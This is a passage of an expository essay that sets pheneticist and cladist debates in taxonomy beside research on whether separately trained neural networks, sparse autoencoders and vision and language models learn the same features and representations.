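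An example with three invented mosquito species shows why recording more characters does not make larval and adult classifications agree. Suppose that species X matches Y on 80% of all larval characters and 60% of all adult ones, and matches Z on 65% of the larval characters and 70% of the adult ones. A specialist on larvae who records enough characters will group X with Y, and a specialist on adults will group X with Z. Recording more characters will only make each specialist more confident.

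Pooling the two lists seems the natural remedy, and Sokal and Sneath did recommend characters from across the life cycle. The similarity then approaches a mixture,

$$s = w\,p_{\text{larva}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{adult}}$$

where *w* is the share of the characters that come from larvae, and the two *p* terms are the proportions that match. If half the characters are larval, X scores 70% with Y and 67.5% with Z, so it joins Y. If only a quarter are larval, the scores are 65% and about 69%, so it joins Z. Giving every character equal weight does not determine *w*, because someone still has to decide how many larval characters to list.

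The choice would not matter if X were closer to Y on both larval and adult characters, because then no mixture of the two could reverse the order. Some real groups, such as the main families of butterflies, come close to this. Members of each family share so many features of the adult skeleton and muscles that almost any subset of those features separates the families.

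## Whether separately trained networks learn the same features

Neural networks allow a stricter test than butterflies or bees because researchers can't rerun evolution, but they can train the same network twice on the same data and change only the random starting weights. If the universality claim is right, both copies should learn the same features. Researchers first have to decide when two features count as the same, and the share of matching features they report depends heavily on that decision.

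### Pairing the features

Researchers first look for each unit's counterpart in the other network. They run both networks on the same inputs, record how strongly every unit responds to each input, and calculate the correlation between each unit in one network and each unit in the other. This is the same correlation, *r*, that Sokal used on the Caminalcules, calculated over photographs or sentences instead of characters. Here are invented results for two image networks, A and B, with three units each.

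| | B1: fur | B2: faces | B3: wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: fur | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2: faces from the left | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| A3: faces from the right | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

Best match pairs each A unit with the B unit it correlates with most, so A2 and A3 are both paired with B2. One-to-one assignment allows each unit at most one partner, and a standard algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total correlation. This pairs A3 with B3, at a correlation of 0.35.

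With a match cut-off of 0.7, best match finds counterparts for all three A units, and one-to-one assignment finds them for two. At 0.9, each method finds a counterpart for one A unit. The best-match result also depends on which network's units are being matched, because only two of the three B units have a partner above 0.7 in A.

### Copies that differ only in their starting weights

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) used both pairing methods on four image networks of the same design, which started from different random weights and ended up almost equally accurate. Some units in the first layer had nearly perfect counterparts in another network, but for others the best correlation was only about 0.3. The two methods mostly agreed. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggested that this happens when two networks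 use different numbers of units for the same concept. If one network covers human faces with six units and another with five, the sixth unit gets an almost unrelated partner.

Both networks in that example can represent the same range of faces. The six units and the five span the same subspace, which is the set of patterns one can make by mixing a few directions. Li and colleagues concluded that networks share many such subspaces without sharing the individual units. But in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018), Wang, Hu and colleagues later compared subspaces in image networks that again differed only in their starting weights, and found less similarity than people generally expected.

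In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested whether separately trained networks learn different units because they are too small to settle on the best set. They made image networks up to 32 times wider, but one-to-one agreement between the units hardly changed. In all but the narrowest networks, agreement was higher between two untrained networks than between two trained ones.

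Brown and colleagues also tested whether the choice of units matters to a network. They took a trained network, replaced the values in a layer with random mixtures of them, and retrained the layers that followed. If the choice of units were arbitrary, the later layers should have learned to undo the mixing. They couldn't, and accuracy fell substantially. A network therefore depends on its particular units, although another network can do equally well with different ones. When Brown and colleagues gave two networks the same first two blocks of layers and trained the rest separately, the later units matched much better. This suggests that small accidents early in a network affect all the layers that follow.

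For language models the most careful count comes from Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They took five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, trained from different random weights, and recorded the response of every neuron (a unit in certain layers) to 100 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With tens of thousands of candidates, a neuron may find a fairly good partner by luck. They therefore subtracted a baseline from each best match and averaged over the four other copies:

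$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)}-\max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big)$$

Here $\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation between neuron *i* and neuron *j* of copy *m*, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the same correlation computed with random mixtures of that copy's neurons. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5, though they admitted that there is "no principled threshold". In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified, compared with about 4% in the small one.

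The few universal neurons are unusually easy to understand. Many respond to a single word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters of the English alphabet each have a neuron that responds to them. Others respond to medical text or to places in Canada. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that such neurons appear early in training, that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages, and that removing them makes the model's predictions significantly worse.

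Bilal Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks on group multiplication, a task simple enough for people to work out what the networks had learned. A group is a set of operations, such as the turns and flips that leave a square looking the same, in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the set. The network has to learn which single operation that is. The networks all drew on one family of solutions, but the members of the family they used varied from one training run to the next. Gurnee and colleagues cite this as "mixed evidence" on universality, which seems right, because a researcher who knew the family would know what to look for in a new network but would still have to check which members it used.

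### One network, many dictionaries

Gurnee and colleagues took their low count as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong units to compare. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find better ones. If they recover a network's real features, two SAEs trained on the same network should find the same features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared the features of two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in their starting weights. They trained both on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE had 32,768 dictionary entries.

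Each entry in an SAE has two directions. One detects the feature in the network's activity, and the SAE adds the other back when it rebuilds that activity. Within a single network, researchers can compare two directions *d* and *d′* by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(d,d')=\frac{\sum_i d_i\,d'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i'^2}}$$

The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Paulo and Belrose paired the entries one to one, once by each kind of direction. They counted an entry as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Very few pairs would pass by chance, even though this threshold allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, because two random directions in this model's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04.

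Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained separately on the language model Pythia shared only 42% of their dictionary entries. On Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, SAEs with about 131,000 entries shared 30%. Training more SAEs increased the share of entries with a match, but slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of these orphans had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE provides a useful way of dividing up a network's activity, but not a complete list of the features the network uses.

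In this work the pairing method made almost no difference, because most entries' nearest neighbours were also their one-to-one partners. The cosine cut-off matters far more. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens of activity from Google's Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million. For 66.6% of the entries, both kinds of direction led to the same partner, but only 2.2% also had both cosines above 0.7. The share of features counted as having counterparts is therefore about two-thirds without the cut-off and almost zero with it.

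The stricter figure is probably closer to what people mean by "the same feature". In another pair of SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues examined, an entry for medical words, particularly about cancer, was paired with one that responded to mathematical expressions and code. Their alignment was between 0.4 and 0.6, so they would have counted as a match under a lower cut-off.

### Is it the network or the tool?

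When two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same network find different features, a difference between networks can't be the reason. The SAEs may have failed to find the network's features, or there may be several equally good ways to divide up the same activity. Similarly, a surveyor can describe a position by its distances north and east, or by its distances north-east and north-west. Either pair of directions can describe any position on the map, even though the pairs have no direction in common.

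Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked for this on a large scale. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each entry reappeared in the other SAEs, again with a cosine cut-off of 0.7. About 52% of the entries reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Relatively few fell in the middle. More training reduced the share of unstable entries at first, but it then levelled off at about 8%.

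Like Sokal with the Caminalcules, Gerasimov and colleagues used a case in which they knew the right answer. They invented 100 features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in varied directions, and the other twenty all lay in a single plane. They then generated artificial activity from these features and trained SAEs on it. The SAEs consistently recovered the eighty almost perfectly across runs. They also found the plane, but a feature learned from it reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe points in a plane about equally well.

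Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. The unstable entries in one SAE dictionary occupy much the same region as those in another, and a simple classifier trained to recognise unstable entries in one dictionary worked nearly as well on another. This is good evidence for the surveyor's explanation, though the region is much less confined than the artificial plane. By one measure it has about 60% as many effective dimensions as the whole space, and two dictionaries can share a region that large more easily than a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

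They also found that the unstable features matter less. Deleting four times as many unstable features as stable ones did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases or broader groups of meanings. A realist can fairly say that SAEs agree best on what the network uses most. But these tests average over a lot of text, so a feature that is rare but crucial when it occurs would look unimportant.

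Another control tested whether the SAE alone produces the stability. Training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, caused the share of stable features to fall sharply. Much of the stability therefore comes from what the network learned. Automatic labelling would not have revealed this difference, because written explanations of the random network's features could still score highly.

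The results still depend heavily on the tool. An older type of SAE, which penalises total activity instead of allowing a fixed number of active entries, gave 81% stable entries and almost no unstable ones. It accounted for 83% of the variation in the network's activity, compared with 89% for the type in the main experiment. SAE features also change with the size of the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Patrick Leask and others, who argued for this reason that the features are not the one correct set of parts, or "canonical units". Pheneticists had the same difficulty, because cutting a phenogram at different levels gave different groups.

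Researchers have proposed making SAEs more consistent by anchoring the directions to examples in the data, imposing an order on the entries, or combining several SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many runs and built a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones, with little loss of accuracy. This is useful for people who need the same labels from one run to the next, but it doesn't show that the chosen features are the network's own. Similarly, if taxonomists agreed to measure similarity by correlation, their agreement wouldn't show that shape matters more than size.

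To separate the two explanations properly, researchers could train several networks from different starting weights, train several SAEs on each, and count matches within and between networks by the same rule. The rule would have to compare how features respond to inputs, because a direction in one network has no meaning in another. If 60% of features matched between two SAEs on the same network and 58% matched between SAEs on different networks, nearly all the disagreement would come from the SAEs. If the figure for different networks were only 20%, the networks themselves would differ. The figures from Paulo and Belrose can't be compared in this way with those from Gurnee and colleagues, because Paulo and Belrose match dictionary directions, while Gurnee and colleagues match neurons.

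### One dictionary for several networks

If networks differ mostly in how they divide a shared space, they should look more alike when researchers compare whole arrangements of features. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for pairs of language models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They matched SAE features by their responses to the same text, then measured how similarly the matched features were arranged in the two models. For middle layers of two Gemma 2 models of different sizes, the similarity was 0.70 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.009 when they paired the features at random.

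That score is calculated after rotating and stretching each model's space to find the best fit. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features, gave only 0.195, though this was still far above the 0.0004 for random pairs. The scores also cover only a minority of the features. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or blank space and kept only those that shared a keyword among their strongest examples, which typically left about 20% of the pairs. The features that passed this filter have similar neighbours in both models, but the scores don't show whether the same is true of the other 80%.

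Lan and colleagues also showed that SAEs trained on too little data can miss a similarity. In one small Pythia model, SAEs trained on 8.2 billion tokens found notable resemblances between the middle and later layers, but SAEs trained on 100 million tokens found almost none between some of those same layers. A low score between two different networks may therefore also be due more to the SAEs than to the networks.

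Another approach trains a shared dictionary from the start. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on several sets of activity at once, often from a model before and after further training, so researchers can see which features both versions share. A universal SAE is trained to reconstruct the activity of every network from dictionary entries activated by just one of them, chosen at random for each batch of data.

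In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) developed a newer shared dictionary for four small language models from different families, which split text into tokens differently. Each model has its own mapping into and out of the dictionary, but all four use the same entries. On average, separate SAEs accounted for 83% of the variation in the models' activity, the shared dictionary for 80%, a universal SAE for 76% and a crosscoder for 57%.

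Such a small loss is impressive, but part of the agreement is there by design. Training rewarded the system for rebuilding one model's activity from another's entries, and it made all four models use the same active entries for each piece of text. A more telling test let each model choose its own 128 entries for a given piece of text, and on average all four picked 59 of the same ones. Earlier kinds of shared dictionary showed less even sharing among the same four models, with many entries serving mainly one model of a pair. How much the models appear to share therefore depends on the method as well as on the models.

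Ognev and colleagues then froze the dictionary and attached a model that had not been used to train it, Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B. They trained only the mappings from the new model into the dictionary and back. The dictionary described Hunyuan's activity as well as an SAE trained for that model alone, and the six features they chose to study closely responded to the same sorts of text in Hunyuan as in the other models. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, obtained a similar result by translating several models into a common space and training one SAE there. It kept 93.8% to 98.8% of the usefulness of separate SAEs. For each of 590 candidate features, they listed the inputs that activated it most strongly in each of two models. The median overlap, measured as the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.569. If two lists with that overlap are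 equally long, they share nearly three-quarters of their inputs.

Features that respond to the same text in different models may not affect the output in the same way. A feature for legal language might help one model predict the next word and have hardly any effect in another. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each shared feature reflected its input and how strongly it affected the output, then compared the scores across models. The correlations were 0.52 for inputs and 0.48 for outputs. Strengthening the same feature pushed all the models toward the same concept in their examples, but features that detected a particular token had no such effect in any model. Tests like these help show whether a feature is something the network uses or only a convenient description of its activity produced by the tool.

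### The features people report

Much of the early evidence for universality consists of features that researchers recognised, such as curve detectors. Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors, and also described a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Training produces both kinds of unit, but the second is harder to name, and researchers are less likely to look for it in other networks.

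The selection can also be deliberate. To illustrate their shared dictionary, Ognev and colleagues started from 13 families of concepts reported in earlier papers, and kept a feature only if it responded to the right concept in all four models and its strongest examples confirmed this. Most candidates failed, and they reported only those that passed. This is a reasonable way to find good examples, and they describe it openly, but nobody could use those examples to estimate how many features are shared. Lan and colleagues' keyword filter has a similar effect, because it is likely to remove pairs of features that match in a way no human would put into words.

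An unbiased estimate of how many features networks share has to start from all the features, or a random sample of them, before anyone has interpreted them. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons, and Paulo and Belrose did it for SAE entries. Their low counts don't contradict the evidence from curve detectors, because a network could share all its named features with other networks and still have thousands of units with no counterpart in any of them.

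## Whether more data brings agreement, and agreement on the truth

Believers in convergence can reply that most of the networks behind these low counts were small, and that agreement should grow with network size and the amount of training data, much as Sokal and Sneath expected similarities to stabilize as more characters were added. But classifiers could come to agree with one another and still be wrong. Biologists can check for this because organisms have a single branching history. A calculation from 1978 shows how badly more data can mislead.

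### Four species and a growing error

In *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading*, Felsenstein (1978) asked whether several methods for estimating phylogeny would find the true tree if biologists kept adding data. One of these methods was the parsimony method that Camin and Sokal published in 1965.

In an example with four species, the true tree pairs A with B and C with D, and a middle branch joins the two pairs. Every character has two states, such as hair or no hair. A character changes with probability *p* on the branches leading to A and to C, and with probability *q* on the other three.

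Only characters that divide the species two against two can help parsimony choose a tree. If A and B have hair and C and D don't, the true tree needs a single change, on the middle branch, while any other pairing needs two. Parsimony therefore selects the pairing that the most characters of this kind support. The expected share of characters that support the true pairing of A with B, and the share that support the false pairing of A with C, are

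$$P_{AB}=2pq(1-p)(1-q)^2+q\left[(1-p)^2(1-q)^2+p^2q^2\right]$$

$$P_{AC}=(1-q)\left[p^2(1-q)^2+(1-p)^2q^2\right]+2pq^2(1-p)(1-q)$$

In each formula, the first term covers characters that stayed the same on the middle branch, and the second covers those that changed there. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$P_{AC}-P_{AB}=(1-2q)\left[p^2-q(1-q)\right]$$

As long as *q* is below one half, the false pairing gets more support whenever *p*² is greater than *q*(1 − *q*).

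| Pairing supported | Equal branches (*p* = *q* = 0.1) | Two long branches (*p* = 0.4, *q* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| A with B (true) | 8.0% | 6.8% |
| A with C (false) | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| A with D (false) | 1.6% | 5.2% |

A character changes on both long branches, A and C, 16% of the time. Because the character has only two states, A and C then usually match by coincidence. Characters that support the true pairing are much less common. They change either on the middle branch (2.9% of all characters) or on both branches of a true pair, such as A and B (3.9%).

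More characters make this error more likely. With 100 characters, the true pairing will beat the pairing of A with C about 8% of the time, by luck. With 1,000, that happens less than once in ten thousand times. Statisticians call a method inconsistent if it fails to approach the right answer as the data grow without limit, and biologists call this failure long-branch attraction. Unequal rates can cause it even without rapid evolution. If the short branches have a 1% chance of change, a 10% chance on the long ones is just enough.

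Overall similarity gives the same false division. With the figures in the right-hand column, B and D match on about 76% of all characters, while A and B match on only 58%. The pheneticists' averaging method would therefore join B and D first and add A and C afterwards. A pheneticist and a cladist with long lists of characters would both separate B and D from A and C, and would be wrong about descent together. (The pheneticist could at least reply that B and D really are the most alike.)

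### Flies, worms and better models

Genome sequencing turned this into a practical problem. In the early 2000s, several comparisons of a hundred or more genes grouped fruit flies with humans and left out the nematode worm *C. elegans*, with strong statistical support. Other studies, some also using many genes, grouped flies with nematodes in a proposed branch of animals that moult. The worm's genes had evolved quickly, and the species that biologists used to root the tree, such as yeast, were very distant relatives. Both therefore sat on long branches, which could have caused the analyses to place the worm too close to the root.

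In 2007 Nicolas Lartillot, Henner Brinkmann and Hervé Philippe re-examined a large set of genes in which the placement of nematodes and flatworms on the evolutionary tree depended on the distant relatives chosen for comparison. A standard model of protein evolution, which assumes the same pattern of substitution at every position in a protein, could wrongly place both groups outside nearly all other bilaterally symmetrical animals. The error disappeared when the researchers used a model that allows the favoured amino acids to differ from one position to another.

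The newer model helps because it accounts for the fact that many positions tolerate only a few amino acids. Two unrelated lineages will often acquire the same amino acid by chance, and a model that underestimates how often this happens counts the match as evidence of kinship. The newer model also predicted held-out data better, which gave the researchers a reason to prefer it regardless of which tree they favored. Most zoologists now accept the moulting animals as a group.

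The support values in the earlier studies measured only the error due to chance, which was very small with a hundred genes. They could not reveal a faulty assumption that affected every gene.

### Counting shared neighbours

There is no known family tree for what a photograph or sentence means, so tests of neural networks mostly measure agreement. Huh and colleagues used a score based on nearest neighbours. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and found the ten items that each model represented as most similar to each item. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

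$$m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

Here *n* is the number of items, *k* is the number of neighbours, and each *N* is the set of neighbours that one model gives item *i*. Two unrelated models would share about one neighbour in a hundred by chance. The highest score, 0.16, means the lists shared 1.6 neighbours out of ten on average.

Huh and colleagues' main evidence for convergence was that these scores rose roughly linearly with the language models' ability to predict text. The scores also rose when the captions were more detailed, as expected if missing information was part of the reason they were low.

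The trend was much less clear with another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the two models' complete similarity tables. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes Huh and colleagues describing it as a "very weak trend". Neighbour counts and complete tables can give different results for the same models, as Sokal's distances and correlations did for the same animals.

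### What chance contributes

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large networks can also score higher because of their width or depth, regardless of what they have learned.

A network's width is the number of entries in its representation of each item. When there are many entries and few items, almost every item is nearly unrelated to every other. Each network's similarity table then has high values where an item is compared with itself and low values everywhere else, so two networks' tables look alike even if the networks have nothing in common. For two sets of random noise with *d* entries for each of *n* items, CKA is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 items, that is 0.11 for 128 entries and 0.5 for 1,024. Real representations are less spread out than noise, but greater width still pushes their CKA scores up. The chance score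 for shared neighbours is *k*/(*n* − 1), which doesn't depend on width.

Depth matters because researchers seldom know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best match. A vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 32 give 384 pairs, any of which could match well by chance. A taxonomist would have the same problem after trying 384 similarity coefficients and publishing the one that best matched a colleague's groups.

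Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture was paired with a random one. They then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers, many times. This shows how high the score can go when there is no real relation between the pictures and the captions. They took as their threshold τ a value that shuffled data exceed no more than 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score *s* for measures that have a maximum of 1:

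$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125, while a perfect score stays at 1.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues had. It lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one arrangement of points can be rotated onto another, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. In a further test, the models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how close those neighbours were.

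Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on the same local neighbourhoods but not on the same overall geometry. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because networks with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but the reverse is not true.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85 for the LLaMA-1 family of language models, and that features of single models predicted this drop. A falling corrected score is therefore weak evidence that larger models agree less with vision models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures differ in more than scale. Shared neighbours depend only on which items are closest, whereas CKA also depends on how similar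 the items are.

### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

Among 1,024 varied pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may be other vehicles because the collection contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested whether the agreement would hold in a collection with closer matches. They kept the same 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbours among a million Wikipedia items, and then among 15 million from the web.

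| Neighbours compared | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest one | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| Nearest ten | 0.135 | 0.008 |

These scores compare DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, with the language model OpenLLaMA. In the largest collection, which had 15 million items, the two models had fewer than one in a hundred nearest neighbours in common. That is far above chance, which is almost zero in a collection that large, but the models still agree very little about which items are most similar.

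Koepke and colleagues suggest how this happens. Given a picture of a car in a large collection, the vision model can find another car in the same pose, while the language model can find a caption that mentions the same make. The two models then pick different pictures as neighbours, though both are good matches.

A larger collection makes any test of this kind harder, so the comparison needs a control. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same enlarged collections. The decline is therefore mostly specific to comparisons between pictures and text.

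Agreement also remained stable when the neighbourhood grew in proportion to the collection. Ten items out of 1,024 are about 1%, and 1% of 15 million is 150,000 items. Koepke and colleagues argue that the neighbourhoods Gröger and colleagues called local were already this coarse. On their reading, the agreement that survived the shuffling test is about broad categories.

Better language models shared more neighbours with DINOv2 in the small collection, but this advantage disappeared among a million items unless the neighbourhood again grew in proportion. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 items, including many newer than those Huh and colleagues had used. When they measured ability by tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, agreement levelled off as ability rose. The old trend line predicted the newer models' scores less accurately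 than their average did. The trend partly continued when ability was measured in two of the ways closer to text prediction. The results from the newer models weaken the case for steady convergence but do not clearly reverse it.

Koepke and colleagues tested whether captions limit agreement by leaving too much out. They used much longer captions, written by an AI model, for pictures from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into classes. Agreement rose with length at first but stopped rising at 100 to 250 words, and it remained below the level that two vision models reached with each other. Even 500 words can't record everything in a photograph, but if missing information were the whole explanation, the extra words should have kept helping.

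They also separated broad differences from detailed ones. When they kept only the three main directions of variation in each model, the agreement between the two models' rankings of distances was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. The added detail was consistent across models of the same kind, so it wasn't noise.

Their results also show that pictures and text share some detail within classes as well as coarse structure, even though vision and language models rarely choose the same closest picture. Within single ImageNet classes, agreement between vision and language models reached 77% to 85% of the agreement between vision models. For the ordering across the whole collection, the figure was only 51% to 58%.

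The neighbour score falls when researchers add several captions for each picture, even though the models haven't changed, because the extra captions take up places in one model's list of neighbours. Real pictures and descriptions don't come in one-to-one pairs, so a low score can partly reflect how many there are of each.

In 2024 Huh and colleagues left open whether their top score meant strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with much left to explain. Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, the senior author of the Platonic paper, for discussing their disagreements. In an interview excerpted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, Isola said that half the field finds the hypothesis obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong, and that he and his coauthors were happy with that. His good-humoured remark doesn't address the new measurements.

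### Translation without a dictionary

Comparisons between language models give much better evidence for a shared geometry. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked with text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into a single list of numbers. They tried to translate one model's lists into another's without having both models' lists for any passage.

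Suppose you have two unlabelled maps of the same islands, one of them turned at an angle. You could line them up by shape alone, but only if the distances on the two maps correspond. Jha and colleagues' program, vec2vec, relies on the same possibility. It trains on separate sets of a million passages from the two models, and its training combines three pressures:

- The translated lists must be hard to tell from the second model's own.
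- Translating a list there and back must recover the original.
- Passages must keep their similarities to one another.

To test the program, they translated a passage's list and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 lists from the second model belonged to the same passage. Three of the models were built from the same earlier network, BERT, and their lists matched almost perfectly without translation, a clear case of agreement through a shared source. Pairs with different starting networks are more informative. Without translation, their lists matched about as often as random guesses, but vec2vec correctly matched between 82% and 100% of passages.

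Accuracy was less consistent on medical records, ranging from 1% to 100% depending on the pair of models. Translation to or from CLIP, a model trained on both pictures and text, reached 72% at best and failed completely for some pairs. Jha and colleagues also had to train from several random starts and keep the best result. They limit their conjecture to networks with the same training goal and the same kind of data, so it doesn't conflict with the poor fine-scale agreement between pictures and text.

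A shared geometry would mean more if one model could use another's representations. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with factual prompts in *Plato's Key*. They gave a language model the words "The capital of Germany is" and replaced its internal state at "Germany" with another model's state at "France". Before the swap, they adjusted the borrowed state using only a rotation and a single change of scale, which preserve the ratios between all distances. If the transfer works, the model answers "Paris".

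Across 20 pairs of models, the median success rate was 41%. Swapping in the model's own state for "France" worked 55% of the time, and random or shuffled rotations never worked more than 2.2% of the time. More flexible adjustments rarely helped, which suggests that the arrangements have similar shapes. Unlike Jha and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues found each rotation using facts that both models had learned.

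### Is scale the cause?

A small model can agree with vision models better than a huge one does, which is evidence against the idea that scale itself causes convergence. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) built a small joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a model that learns to give similar representations to two related inputs. They trained it on texts that accompany web images, using two descriptions of the same scene as the related inputs. With 109 million adjustable weights, it scored 0.184 on the original test of 1,024 items, while a language model with 72 billion weights scored 0.154.

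A model that learned to predict the next word of the same texts needed 42 times as many training samples to reach the score that the JEPA reached after 21.6 million, so the texts themselves don't explain the difference. Balestriero and LeCun conclude that the choice of related pairs matters more than scale alone. But they measured agreement with the nearest ten of 1,024 items, so the gain is in coarse agreement.

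They also prove that, under ideal conditions, such networks learn the same representation up to a rotation, whatever kind of data they receive. The proof requires that every observation reveal the complete state of the world, that the related pairs link the same states in each kind of data, and that the training goal have only one best solution, apart from rotations.

*Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) argues that the last condition can fail in the case that motivates the theorem. Suppose a world contains only a shark, a salmon and a cow, and the related pairs are always two views of the same animal. One network places the animals on a line with the shark at one end, the salmon at the other and the cow halfway between. Another places the shark and salmon together and the cow far away. Each network represents both views of an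 animal identically, so both meet the training goal perfectly, but their arrangements have a correlation of zero.

The theorem can still hold if some of the related pairs link different states, such as a shark and a salmon, because those pairs train the network to place certain animals near each other. But Li points out that captions leave out part of a picture, so the experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions. Similarly, a proof that a phylogenetic method finds the true tree holds only if the method's model of evolution is right.

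Comparisons among vision models also suggest that scale alone does not explain agreement. Hebart (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, broke down the similarities between objects in 162 models into a small number of dimensions and counted how often each reappeared across models. The widely shared dimensions reflected concepts more than the less common ones did. Differences in the models' size, performance, design and training data did not explain which dimensions were shared.

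Agreement between image models and text models is well supported for coarse classes, such as vehicles versus animals, and partial for the order of items within a class. It mostly fails for the closest matches. Agreement among language models goes much further, down to individual passages and facts, but these models also share the most training data.

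## Whether machine groupings match the ones people make

Two neural networks can agree about every picture and still group things in a way that no person would. Only a direct comparison with people can show whether machine groupings match human ones, and biologists made such comparisons long before large neural networks existed.

### Children and systematists

In *An Experiment in Taxonomic Judgment* (1980), Sokal and Rohlf asked 22 people, from leading systematists to children, to group the living Caminalcules, imaginary animals whose family tree Camin had designed. Some must have made more than one classification, since Sokal counts 49.

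The classifications varied widely, and the children did as well as the professionals, because Caminalcules are invented animals that nobody has any experience of. A bee specialist knows which parts of a bee to examine, but that knowledge is little help with Caminalcules.

Sokal and Rohlf also worked out which features people had relied on. Four to six of the 112 characters were enough to predict most of any one person's choices. The pheneticists' computer had given equal weight to dozens of characters, so people were clearly using a different method. Still, their groupings came closest to the computer classification calculated from correlations, which mainly reflect shape. They were furthest from the true tree, even when the people who made them called them phylogenetic, so people who tried to group by descent mostly grouped by resemblance.

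Five characters can give roughly the same groups as eighty if the characters are closely linked, because a few of them then carry most of the information in the long list, and it hardly matters which few. The anthropologist Boster, in *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology*, gives the example of a gull, a jay and a cardinal. One person picks the gull as the odd one out because its feet are webbed, another because its beak is long, and a third because its head has no crest. They agree because these features go together in the three birds. Sneath had a similar thought on his London bus. The Caminalcules' characters are probably less closely linked than this, or people's groupings would have varied less.

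### Counting names

Folk taxonomies, the plant and animal categories that communities use every day, provide a larger body of evidence. In the 1960s Jared Diamond studied the bird names of the Fore people of New Guinea and found that 85% of 110 names matched scientific taxa.

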